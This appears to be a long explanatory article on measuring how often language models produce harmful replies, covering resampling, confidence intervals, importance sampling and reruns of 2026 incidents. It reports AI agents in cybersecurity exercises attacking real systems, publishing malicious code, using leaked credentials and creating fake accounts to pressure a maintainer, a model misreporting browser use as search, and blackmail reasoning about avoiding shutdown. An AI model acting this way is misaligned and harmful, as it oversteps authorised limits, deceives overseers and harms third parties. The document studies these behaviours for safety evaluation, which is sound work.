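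Researchers have since tried to extend the protection further into the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues made a model more robust by training it on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm get clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. Inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn can then make it refuse mid-reply. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training, measured on a log scale.

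*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that ordinary training examples, which refuse from start to finish, concentrate learning on the early tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It proposes having the model write an assessment and an explicit decision before it responds, which moves the decisive draws to the assessment.

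Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, measured how much a single token can affect a model's next action. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, 252 dilemmas in which it could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. The model first chose harm or refusal with a single token, then acted by issuing a command to a simulated tool. The researchers inserted each token in turn and sampled the next action, so they could see what followed even choices the model rarely made. The model acted harmfully about 98 percent of the time after the harmful token and 3 percent of the time after the refusal token.

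If w is the probability of the harmful token, the harm rate in this experiment is therefore about 0.034 + 0.947w. In the running example, where w is the probability of "Sure", the harm rate is 0.01 + 0.89w. Inserting the token is a fair test here because the network's only input is the text. It computes the same probabilities whether it sampled the token or a researcher inserted it.

But the experiment required the model to decide in one token. Jaipersaud and Creager also put 94 of the dilemmas into a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant facts. It acted harmfully in only 2.8 percent of those runs, and 84 percent ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Runs like these may contain no single token at which the model chose between the harmful action and refusal.

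### Forks later in the reply

Researchers have mostly traced whole curves for mathematics and factual questions, where checking an answer is easier than judging harm. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) sketches the same method for a toxic joke, with an illustrative score that jumps from 0.1 to 0.7 at one point. Investigators have also resampled transcripts of real incidents, as a later section describes.

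Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls tokens that sharply change the chance of success "pivotal tokens". In one example, GPT-4o began a mathematics problem with a 0.31 chance of solving it, and the researchers sampled 529 continuations after each token. The chance rose sharply when the model drew "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of "product", which had 0.66. Many less likely tokens in the same solution changed the chance very little, so an investigator can't find the decisive draws just by looking for improbable ones. Pivotal tokens aren't always mistakes, either. In another example, the model chose between two valid ways to rearrange an equation, and it was more likely to finish correctly with one than with the other.

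To save computation, the report's method measures the chance of success at both ends of a passage and splits the passage only if the two differ enough. This can miss changes that cancel out. In the third reply in the table, the harm rate is 0.052 before "Sure" and 0.01 after the model backs out, so the search might skip everything in between. That would matter little here, but the search could also miss a draw that made a dangerous reply safer and a later draw that undid the improvement.

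Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, tested how common sharp changes are. They took a reply from GPT-3.5 to each of about 30 questions in seven tasks, tried alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent at every position, and sampled 30 continuations from each. Using a statistical model, they found at least one abrupt change in 27 to 43 percent of replies to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, 63 percent for a letter puzzle, 7 percent for short stories and none for a coin-flip puzzle. In one reply, the most likely answer was the correct actress, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where GPT-3.5 wrote "Mia" and the answer became Mia Sara. In another, the answer to an arithmetic problem depended on whether GPT-3.5 opened a parenthesis.

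The 5 percent cutoff would be a problem in a search for rare harm. "Sure" has a probability of 0.047 in the running example, so an investigator who started from the model's usual refusal would never test it. She would have to start from a harmful reply or test far less likely tokens, which would take much more computation.

Many apparent forks are only noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled hundreds of continuations at each position from two small models. The resulting curves were smooth except for a few sharp changes, while curves from 20 continuations had many fluctuations that could be mistaken for forks. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many. Averaging neighboring points between forks avoids some of this extra sampling, although it was slightly less accurate than the raw data around the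 largest forks.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, count a drop in the chance of a correct answer only if it exceeds 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. They sampled 64 continuations at each position they tested in 1,610 solutions by seven small models. For the incorrect solutions, they then sampled new continuations from just before and just after the token at the first such drop. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of problems, 60 percent of the new continuations from before the token were correct, against 23 percent from after it. The new samples matter because the tokens were chosen for looking worst in the original samples, which was partly due to chance.

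Depending on the model, between 9 and 48 percent of these "cliff tokens" were ones the model had chosen with a probability above about 0.99. If the continuations use the same sampling settings, such a token can't change the true rate by more than about 0.01, but the test requires a drop of at least 0.18. Most of the drops at these high-probability tokens are therefore probably sampling error. Even if the true rate stayed at one half throughout a 300-token solution, the test would flag about one token by chance.

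The study took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs, or about two and a half hours per solution. Sampling 100 continuations from each token of a 300-token reply generates about 4.5 million tokens if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. Doubling the reply's length quadruples that total.

### Ideas that come back

For long reasoning, researchers usually reduce computation by sampling continuations at each sentence instead of each token. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. At these lengths, that takes about 30 million tokens per solution, while sampling 100 at each token would take nearly 900 million. To measure a sentence's effect, they compared continuations that kept it with continuations where the model replaced it with something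 different.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that did the calculations. In one solution, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it began converting the number to decimal in sentence 13, which led it to the right answer, 19. The calculations were also necessary, but the decision to convert had largely determined which ones the model would do.

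Replacing a sentence may have little effect if the model makes the same point again two sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a fictional scenario where a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers took 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations at every sentence of the reasoning.

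When the researchers replaced each sentence in the model's reasoning once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they instead kept replacing a sentence's content until it stopped reappearing, planning sentences stood out as more important. Sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to the outcome. An investigator who only read the transcript might well have named self-preservation as the cause.

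If the model would have reached a harmful plan anyway, removing the plan once still leaves the model likely to reach it again. The harm rate barely changes when such a plan first appears, because it was already high. Later draws can also prevent a failure that an earlier draw made likely. In the study by Ko and colleagues, 32.4 percent of the solutions with a cliff token still ended correctly. In one of these, the chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself. Neither drop came at the arithmetic error, so the token that makes a failure likely may not be the one that looks wrong.

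Writing alternative sentences by hand, rather than waiting for the model to produce them, can give misleading results. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts into the blackmail reasoning. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs had little effect on average. When they resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether. The handwritten and copied sentences often fitted the surrounding reasoning badly, and the model ignored or soon reversed them. To learn what another draw would have led to, an investigator should use alternatives that the model might have drawn, and weight each by its probability.

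### When the rate climbs gradually

Sometimes no single draw stands out as decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. Across 40 questions, the chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had seen the hint, so some of the hint's influence was that the model corrected itself less often.

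A harmful reply could develop in the same way. If the harm rate rose from 0.05 to 1 in 95 equal steps, the draws would add 0.95 in total, but redrawing any one of those tokens would lower the rate by only 0.01 on average. Where the rate is near 0.5, an investigator would need about 20,000 continuations from just before a token and another 20,000 from just after it to distinguish a change of 0.01 from noise.

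In such a case she would learn more by changing the prompt and comparing the starting rates. Macar and colleagues selected questions where the hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. That increase is present before the model draws its first token, because the hint is already in the prompt.

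## How often would the same prompt have led to harm?

An investigator can estimate a harm rate by sampling n replies to the same prompt. If k of them are harmful, her estimate is k/n. In the running example the true rate is 0.052, so 100 runs will produce about five harmful replies on average. They could easily produce two or nine, so she should report a range as well as an estimate.

The range of plausible rates of harmful replies is usually given as a 95 percent confidence interval. The Clopper-Pearson method, one standard way to calculate it, excludes any rate that would give a count at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, less than 2.5 percent of the time. Five harmful replies in 100 give an interval from 1.6 to 11.3 percent, while 52 in 1,000 give a narrower one, from about 4 to 7 percent.

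When harm is rare, the precision of its estimated rate depends on the number of harmful replies rather than the number of runs. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of harmful replies. Ten harmful replies therefore give an error of about 32 percent. This is why Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 takes around a million runs.

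The estimate should exclude the harmful reply that started the investigation. The investigator chose this prompt because of that reply, so including it would bias the estimate upward.

### When every reply is harmless

If none of the n replies is harmful, the estimate is zero, but the true rate may not be. A model with harm rate p gives n harmless replies in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

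p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The investigator can then say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 3/n. It means that a model with a higher rate would have produced such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. In the running example, 20 runs have a 34 percent chance of producing no harmful reply, and that result would rule out only rates above 14 percent. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million harmless replies.

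Safety benchmarks usually test a model once on each of many prompts, and the same arithmetic applies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that zero harmful replies to 520 prompts puts an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the failure rate. A model that fails once in a thousand replies would complete a 313-prompt benchmark without a failure 73 percent of the time. These limits apply to the average over prompts like those in the benchmark, so a model can satisfy them and still fail half the time on one particular prompt.

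A reported rate of "0 percent" means little without the number of runs and how the developer counted them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from several developers and finds that the developers count different things. An OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. If the developer doesn't explain its rounding, "0 percent" may also be a small nonzero rate rounded down.

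### Ten thousand replies to each query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no added text designed to get around safety training. Each model answered each query once with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. Another model judged whether the replies were harmful.

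| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of queries that drew at least one harmful reply among the 10,000 sampled, not the share of replies that were harmful. Sampling more replies could raise this figure but not lower it. The number of replies can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 replies per query, and to more queries after that.

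The table's two columns differ in the number of tries as well as the temperature, so the table doesn't show that one reply at a temperature of 1 is much more dangerous than one greedy reply.

With so many tries, the judge has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63 percent of safe queries would end up in the last column. Its error rate on Olmo's replies must have been lower than that, since one in 50,000 would be enough to explain the whole 17.9 percent. It may have made more mistakes on other models' replies. Some of the flagged replies were certainly of the kind the benchmark is meant to detect. In one, Llama-3.1-8B warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes".

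### Sampling from a more dangerous model

Ten thousand replies to each of 313 queries come to more than three million per model, and nearly all of the safer models' replies were harmless. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had already described the general problem. When a probability is far below 1/n, the average of n runs is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller. Wu and Hilton generated random prompts and ran small models at temperature zero, so the randomness came only from the prompts. They then estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The most accurate methods generated prompts that favored the token, then corrected for that bias.

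This technique is called importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues applied it to the replies. They sampled from a proposal distribution, in this case an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often. They then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated harm rate = (1/n) × sum over i of [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th reply, p(x_i) is its probability under the original model, q(x_i) is its probability under the proposal, and h(x_i) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 if not. A reply that is ten times as likely under the proposal as under the original model gets a weight of one tenth.

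Suppose that in the running example the proposal opens with "Sure" half the time instead of 4.7 percent of the time, and is otherwise the same as the original. Each harmful reply that opens with "Sure" then counts for 0.047/0.5, or 0.094, and each one that opens with "I can't" counts for 0.953/0.5, or 1.906. The expected estimate is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.094 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.906 ≈ 0.052

which is the correct rate. The estimate is as precise as one from about 2.5 times as many ordinary runs.

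A more extreme proposal can do worse. If it opened with "Sure" 99 percent of the time, only one reply in 10,000 would be a refusal that leads to harm, with a weight of 95. In nine out of ten experiments of 1,000 replies, no such reply would appear, and the estimate would be about 0.042. In most of the others, one would appear, and the estimate would be about 0.14. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage, meaning that the proposal makes harm common but rarely produces it in some of the ways the original model does.

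Angell and colleagues chose their proposals to keep such errors small. Their estimates matched brute-force counts with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. But they could test this only where brute force works. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate between 0.00048 and 0.0018, and they excluded queries for which brute force found no harm from the comparison. The paper's estimate of 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4 is therefore far below the rates they could check.

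The method also needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model. Yang and colleagues add that building the proposal requires examples of the harm, and for very rare harms, finding them may be as hard as estimating the rate. They trained a proposal without such examples and tested it on two small models, using events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For token events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. It remains to be tested on harm, which is harder to define than the presence of a token.

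Liu and colleagues generate many replies in parallel from the original model, without a proposal. Their method pauses at intervals to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies replies in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same. If it replaces a lone reply of weight 0.001 with ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.0001. Poor grouping wastes computation, but the estimate is still correct on average.

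### Does a lower temperature make a model safer?

Lowering the temperature makes the more likely opening even more likely. In the running example that opening is a refusal, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes "Sure" about 19 times rarer and lowers the harm rate. Suppose that for another prompt the logit of "Sure" is 0.5 higher than that of "I can't", and the chances of harm after each opening stay the same. The harm rate is then 0.56 if the software samples the opening at T = 1, 0.66 at T = 0.5 and 0.90 at T = 0.

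The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
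|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

The models made less consistent decisions at higher temperatures, but they did not comply more often. The lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0 percent, came at a temperature of 1. Larsen warns that the low rate may reflect replies too incoherent to help anyone rather than better refusals. Even so, the result is evidence against treating consistency as a measure of safety, since a model that always complied would also be perfectly consistent.

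Labels changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts even at temperature zero, where tokens are not sampled at random. Some of these changes came from rounding differences between runs, and others from inconsistent labeling by the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge assigned different labels to the replies for nine of them, so it caused at least 9 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature zero. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for about 50 of the 81.

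Many flips were also fairly mild. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9 percent of prompts flipped, but this fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial help as refusal and to 17.8 percent when partial help counted as compliance. Flip rates can also understate risk, because each prompt was run only five times. A prompt that leads to harm once in a hundred replies would produce a harmful reply in only about 5 percent of such tests.

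Two other studies repeated each prompt more times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran every combination of model, prompt and temperature 100 times. About 5.5 percent of replies at temperature zero were failures, and the rates at other temperatures differed only modestly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after 20 to 50 replies per prompt. That many replies can reveal common failures, but a prompt that produces 50 harmless replies could still have a failure rate of nearly 6 percent.

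Setting the temperature to zero mainly concentrates the harm on fewer prompts. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful greedy replies to five of the 313 queries. At temperature zero, those five would lead to harm almost every time, while the rare harmful replies to the others would nearly disappear. An operator whose users often send prompts like those five would therefore get more harmful replies by lowering the temperature.

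### From one prompt to a million a day

A harm rate of one in a million over a million queries a day gives an expected one harmful reply a day. The harm doesn't arrive on schedule, though. The chance of at least one harmful reply on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

so about 37 percent of days would pass without any, and about 26 percent would bring two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one is 99.9 percent.

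Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If one in a million led to a harmful reply, there would be 2,500 harmful replies a day. This calculation is valid only if one in a million is the average rate over all messages. If that rate applies only to a certain dangerous request, and one message in 10,000 contains that request, the expected number is one harmful reply every four days.

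An average over many prompts can depend almost entirely on the worst of them. If one prompt in a thousand has a harm rate of 0.01 and the rest have rates of one in a billion, the average is one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the one bad prompt. A test with a few hundred prompts would probably miss it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than they test:

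1. Estimate the probability p that each test prompt leads to the behavior.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in 100,000, say, would exceed, and convert that score back to a probability.

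The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, suppose the tenth-highest probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives a forecast for the highest probability of about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017, or one in 60, among 100,000.

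If n prompts each get one reply, and prompt i leads to harm with probability p_i, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single prompt is likely to cause harm.

Researchers tested the forecasts on several Claude models, using prompts that asked for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability of harm among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of the worst prompt, however, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Each forecast extends a line fitted to only ten prompts, so a different test set can change the line's slope. To save computation, most of the tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence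 instead of the probability of any harmful reply.

Angell and colleagues replaced that single sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They had another model reword the benchmark queries and wrote no new attacks. They then used 30 percent of the resulting 7,725 prompts to predict the worst rates among the rest, and the predictions were close. The random split probably put rewordings of the same query in both groups, which would make prediction easier than for new queries.

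All these forecasts assume that users will send prompts like those in the test. OpenAI tries to make the test prompts realistic by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior and checked the forecasts against real use after release.

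OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues expected the model to use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but found that it did so in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model, but it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least half.

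Even this much data is too little to measure the rarest harms. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has a 90 percent chance of never appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Judges' mistakes and small rewordings

When harm is rare, a judge that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless replies can greatly inflate the measured rate. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 100 times too high, and about 99 of every 100 flagged replies will be harmless. Missed harms distort the rate less, because a judge that misses half of them only halves it. The investigator can correct wrong flags with little effort by reading every flagged reply, but to find missed harms she would have to read the unflagged replies, of which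 there may be millions.

Judges also differ in what they label as harmful. In Larsen's study, two judge models labeled the same 35,005 replies, and their labels matched on 89.1 percent of them. One labeled 5.6 percent of the replies as full compliance and the other 8.3 percent, a larger gap than sampling error could produce with that many replies.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change how often it leads to harm. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 queries in 25 ways, without trying to make them better at getting around safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated harm rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A typical rewording would have changed the rate less, and the original rate is too low to check by sampling replies directly. But ordinary sampling confirmed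 that the rewordings with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful replies.

Averages also depend on the choice of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated several sets of artificial prompts and measured how often models responded with extremely long or repetitive text. The probabilities varied greatly between sets, and the researchers warn against treating any of them as the rate real users would encounter.

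After an incident, an investigator can estimate how likely that user was to receive a harmful reply by resampling replies to the exact prompt. Another user who asked the same thing in slightly different words may have faced a risk thousands of times higher or lower. To estimate the risk to users in general, the investigator has to resample replies to many wordings, weight each wording by how often people use it, and report how widely the rates of harmful replies vary.

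## What did re-running real incidents show?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked real companies and people outside the tests. Investigators had saved transcripts of the runs, so they could resample from a chosen point and count how often the model did the same thing again. These counts help show whether an incident came from unusual token draws in one run or whether the model was likely to behave that way in that situation.

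Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that began as exercises in which a model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

### An attack that stopped

In one run, an unreleased research model's practice target shut down partway through, and the model searched for it on the internet. After a long series of tests, the model concluded that the internet it was using was a replica built for the exercise. It then attacked strangers' machines and got into one of them. On its 1,238th use of an outside tool, it wrote that it recognized a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack.

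The transcript appears to show the model making a mistake and correcting it when the evidence became clear. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from that point and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. The researchers also tried changing the company's details, or writing the opening words of the model's reasoning themselves.

| Change before the restart | Reruns that stopped within ten actions |
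|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The good outcome may have been due to luck. The chance of stopping within ten actions was 0.055 at the restart point, and the draws made after that point in the original run raised it to 1.

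The difference between 0 and 100 percent is too large to be noise. The drop from 5.5 percent to 0 is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of reruns. A model with a true rate of 5.5 percent would produce no stops in 53 reruns about 5 percent of the time.

The last row of the table also helps locate the decisive draws. Inserted text has the same effect as text the model wrote, so the model would almost always have stopped if it had written that statement itself at the start of its reasoning. It stopped in only 5.5 percent of the unedited reruns, so it can't have opened that way much more often than that. The company's name was already in the transcript, but the reruns usually lacked a plain statement of what the name meant.

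The mistake that led to the attack was much more typical. When the researchers replayed the model's tests of the internet, it concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation. Changing the instructions made more difference than any random token draw. When the instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of losing its target.

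### Would it have stopped eventually?

Ten actions are a small part of a run that lasted more than 1,300. A model that rarely stops in any one stretch may still stop before long, and Anthropic's researchers say they are unsure whether this one would have. Suppose that every stretch of ten actions brings a 5.5 percent chance of stopping, whatever happened in the stretches before it. The chance of stopping within n actions is then

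1 − (1 − 0.055)^(n/10)

About half of the runs (1 − 0.945^12, or 0.49) would stop within 120 actions, and more than 99 percent would stop within 1,000.

The same 5.5 percent could also come from a mixture of runs with different chances of stopping. For example, the model might immediately settle on reasoning that rules out stopping in half of the reruns, and have an 11 percent chance of stopping in each stretch of the other half. An experiment that ends after ten actions can't distinguish between these possibilities.

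| Runs that can stop | Their chance per ten actions | Stopped within 10 actions | Stopped within 120 | Ever stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.5% | 5.5% | 49% | 100% |
| Half | 11% | 5.5% | 38% | 50% |
| One in ten | 55% | 5.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 5.5% | 100% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

A model's decisions can be strongly correlated even though the sampler uses a new random number for every token. Once the model has written that a company is part of the exercise, that sentence remains in its input and makes similar sentences more likely.

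Longer reruns would help settle the question. If the researchers let 200 reruns continue for 120 actions each, about 99 should stop under independence, compared with 11 in the most correlated case. This would take about 12 times as much computation as stopping after ten actions, and the results would depend more on simulated responses from outside tools, since the researchers could not let the model attack the real company again.

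The starting figure is also uncertain. If it came from 11 stops in 200 reruns, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 3 to 10 percent. Even assuming independence, it could then take anywhere from 70 to 230 actions for half of the runs to stop.

### An attack that kept going

Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The model published malicious code in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those machines leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it kept describing the internet as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real.

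The researchers restarted this run from two early points: action 58, when the model was still exploring, and action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. Before each restart they planted evidence that the internet was real, evidence that it was fake, or nothing, and then let the model continue for five turns. With evidence of a real internet planted at action 67, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns from action 67, whichever evidence it saw, and in 74 to 89 percent of reruns from action 58.

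The draws probably affected when the model acted more than whether it would. A rate of 45 percent means that other draws could have delayed the plan, but five turns without a harmful action don't amount to abandoning it. In the original run, the model took more than 1,300 further actions to get past obstacles before it published the code, so it had many opportunities to return to the idea.

Only an unmistakable message changed this. When the researchers added a line stating that the model was connected to a live machine on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route. In 22 percent of reruns, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

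They also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They inserted it near points where the model had taken harmful actions, and varied how many turns came between the reminder and the action.

| Turns since the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

If these round figures come from about 20 reruns each, the differences between 55, 45 and 40 percent could easily be noise, but the fall from 90 to 40 could not. The model's continued activity after the reminder seems to have weakened the reminder's effect. Anthropic calls this momentum and reports the same pattern in the research model's transcript. This counts against treating the 5.5 percent as independent across stretches, because a run that doesn't stop in one stretch may be less likely to stop in the next.

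Momentum does not always last. In long runs, the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, a step called compaction. When the researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run with questions, the rate at which the model acknowledged possible real-world harm had fallen to near zero after one compaction and rose to about 40 percent after the next. A summary can therefore remove some of the text that keeps a model on course, or make that text more influential.

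Comparisons with other models are further evidence of disposition. When rerun from action 67, Mythos 5 proceeded on the next turn about 77 percent of the time. (This is higher than the 45 percent above, presumably because the two tests counted different things as proceeding.) Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never proceeded from the same text, and most of the other models proceeded in a third to a half of reruns. All the models sampled from identical transcripts, so the differences must come from the probabilities they assign.

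Training may be part of the reason. Anthropic had prepared exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, but left them out of the final version's training for Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A test version trained with more such exercises gave less biased reasoning in simulations. This suggests that, of the four candidates in the running example, the cause was the distribution rather than a token or a random number.

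In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target in four separate runs of one exercise and attacked it. If this mistake were improbable, it would be very unlikely to happen in four independent runs. But the runs may not have been independent, because the model found user accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

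In reruns of the Opus 4.7 transcript, the model engaged with the company's system about 69 percent of the time, but in most of these cases it only read data. It tried to alter data, get around access controls or scan the system in 21 percent. Adding proof that the company was real changed almost nothing. A notice that access was not permitted cut the total from 69 to 23 percent, and a forceful note from the operator cut it to zero. The attack was therefore typical of this model under this prompt, but the damage in the worst run, which included deleting a user's account, depended more on chance.

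### Nine runs out of 43

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the models internet access. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate is 10 to 36 percent. The tenth was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the ten had been distributed at random among these 78 runs, the chance of GPT-5.6 Sol having one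 or none would have been about 2 percent.

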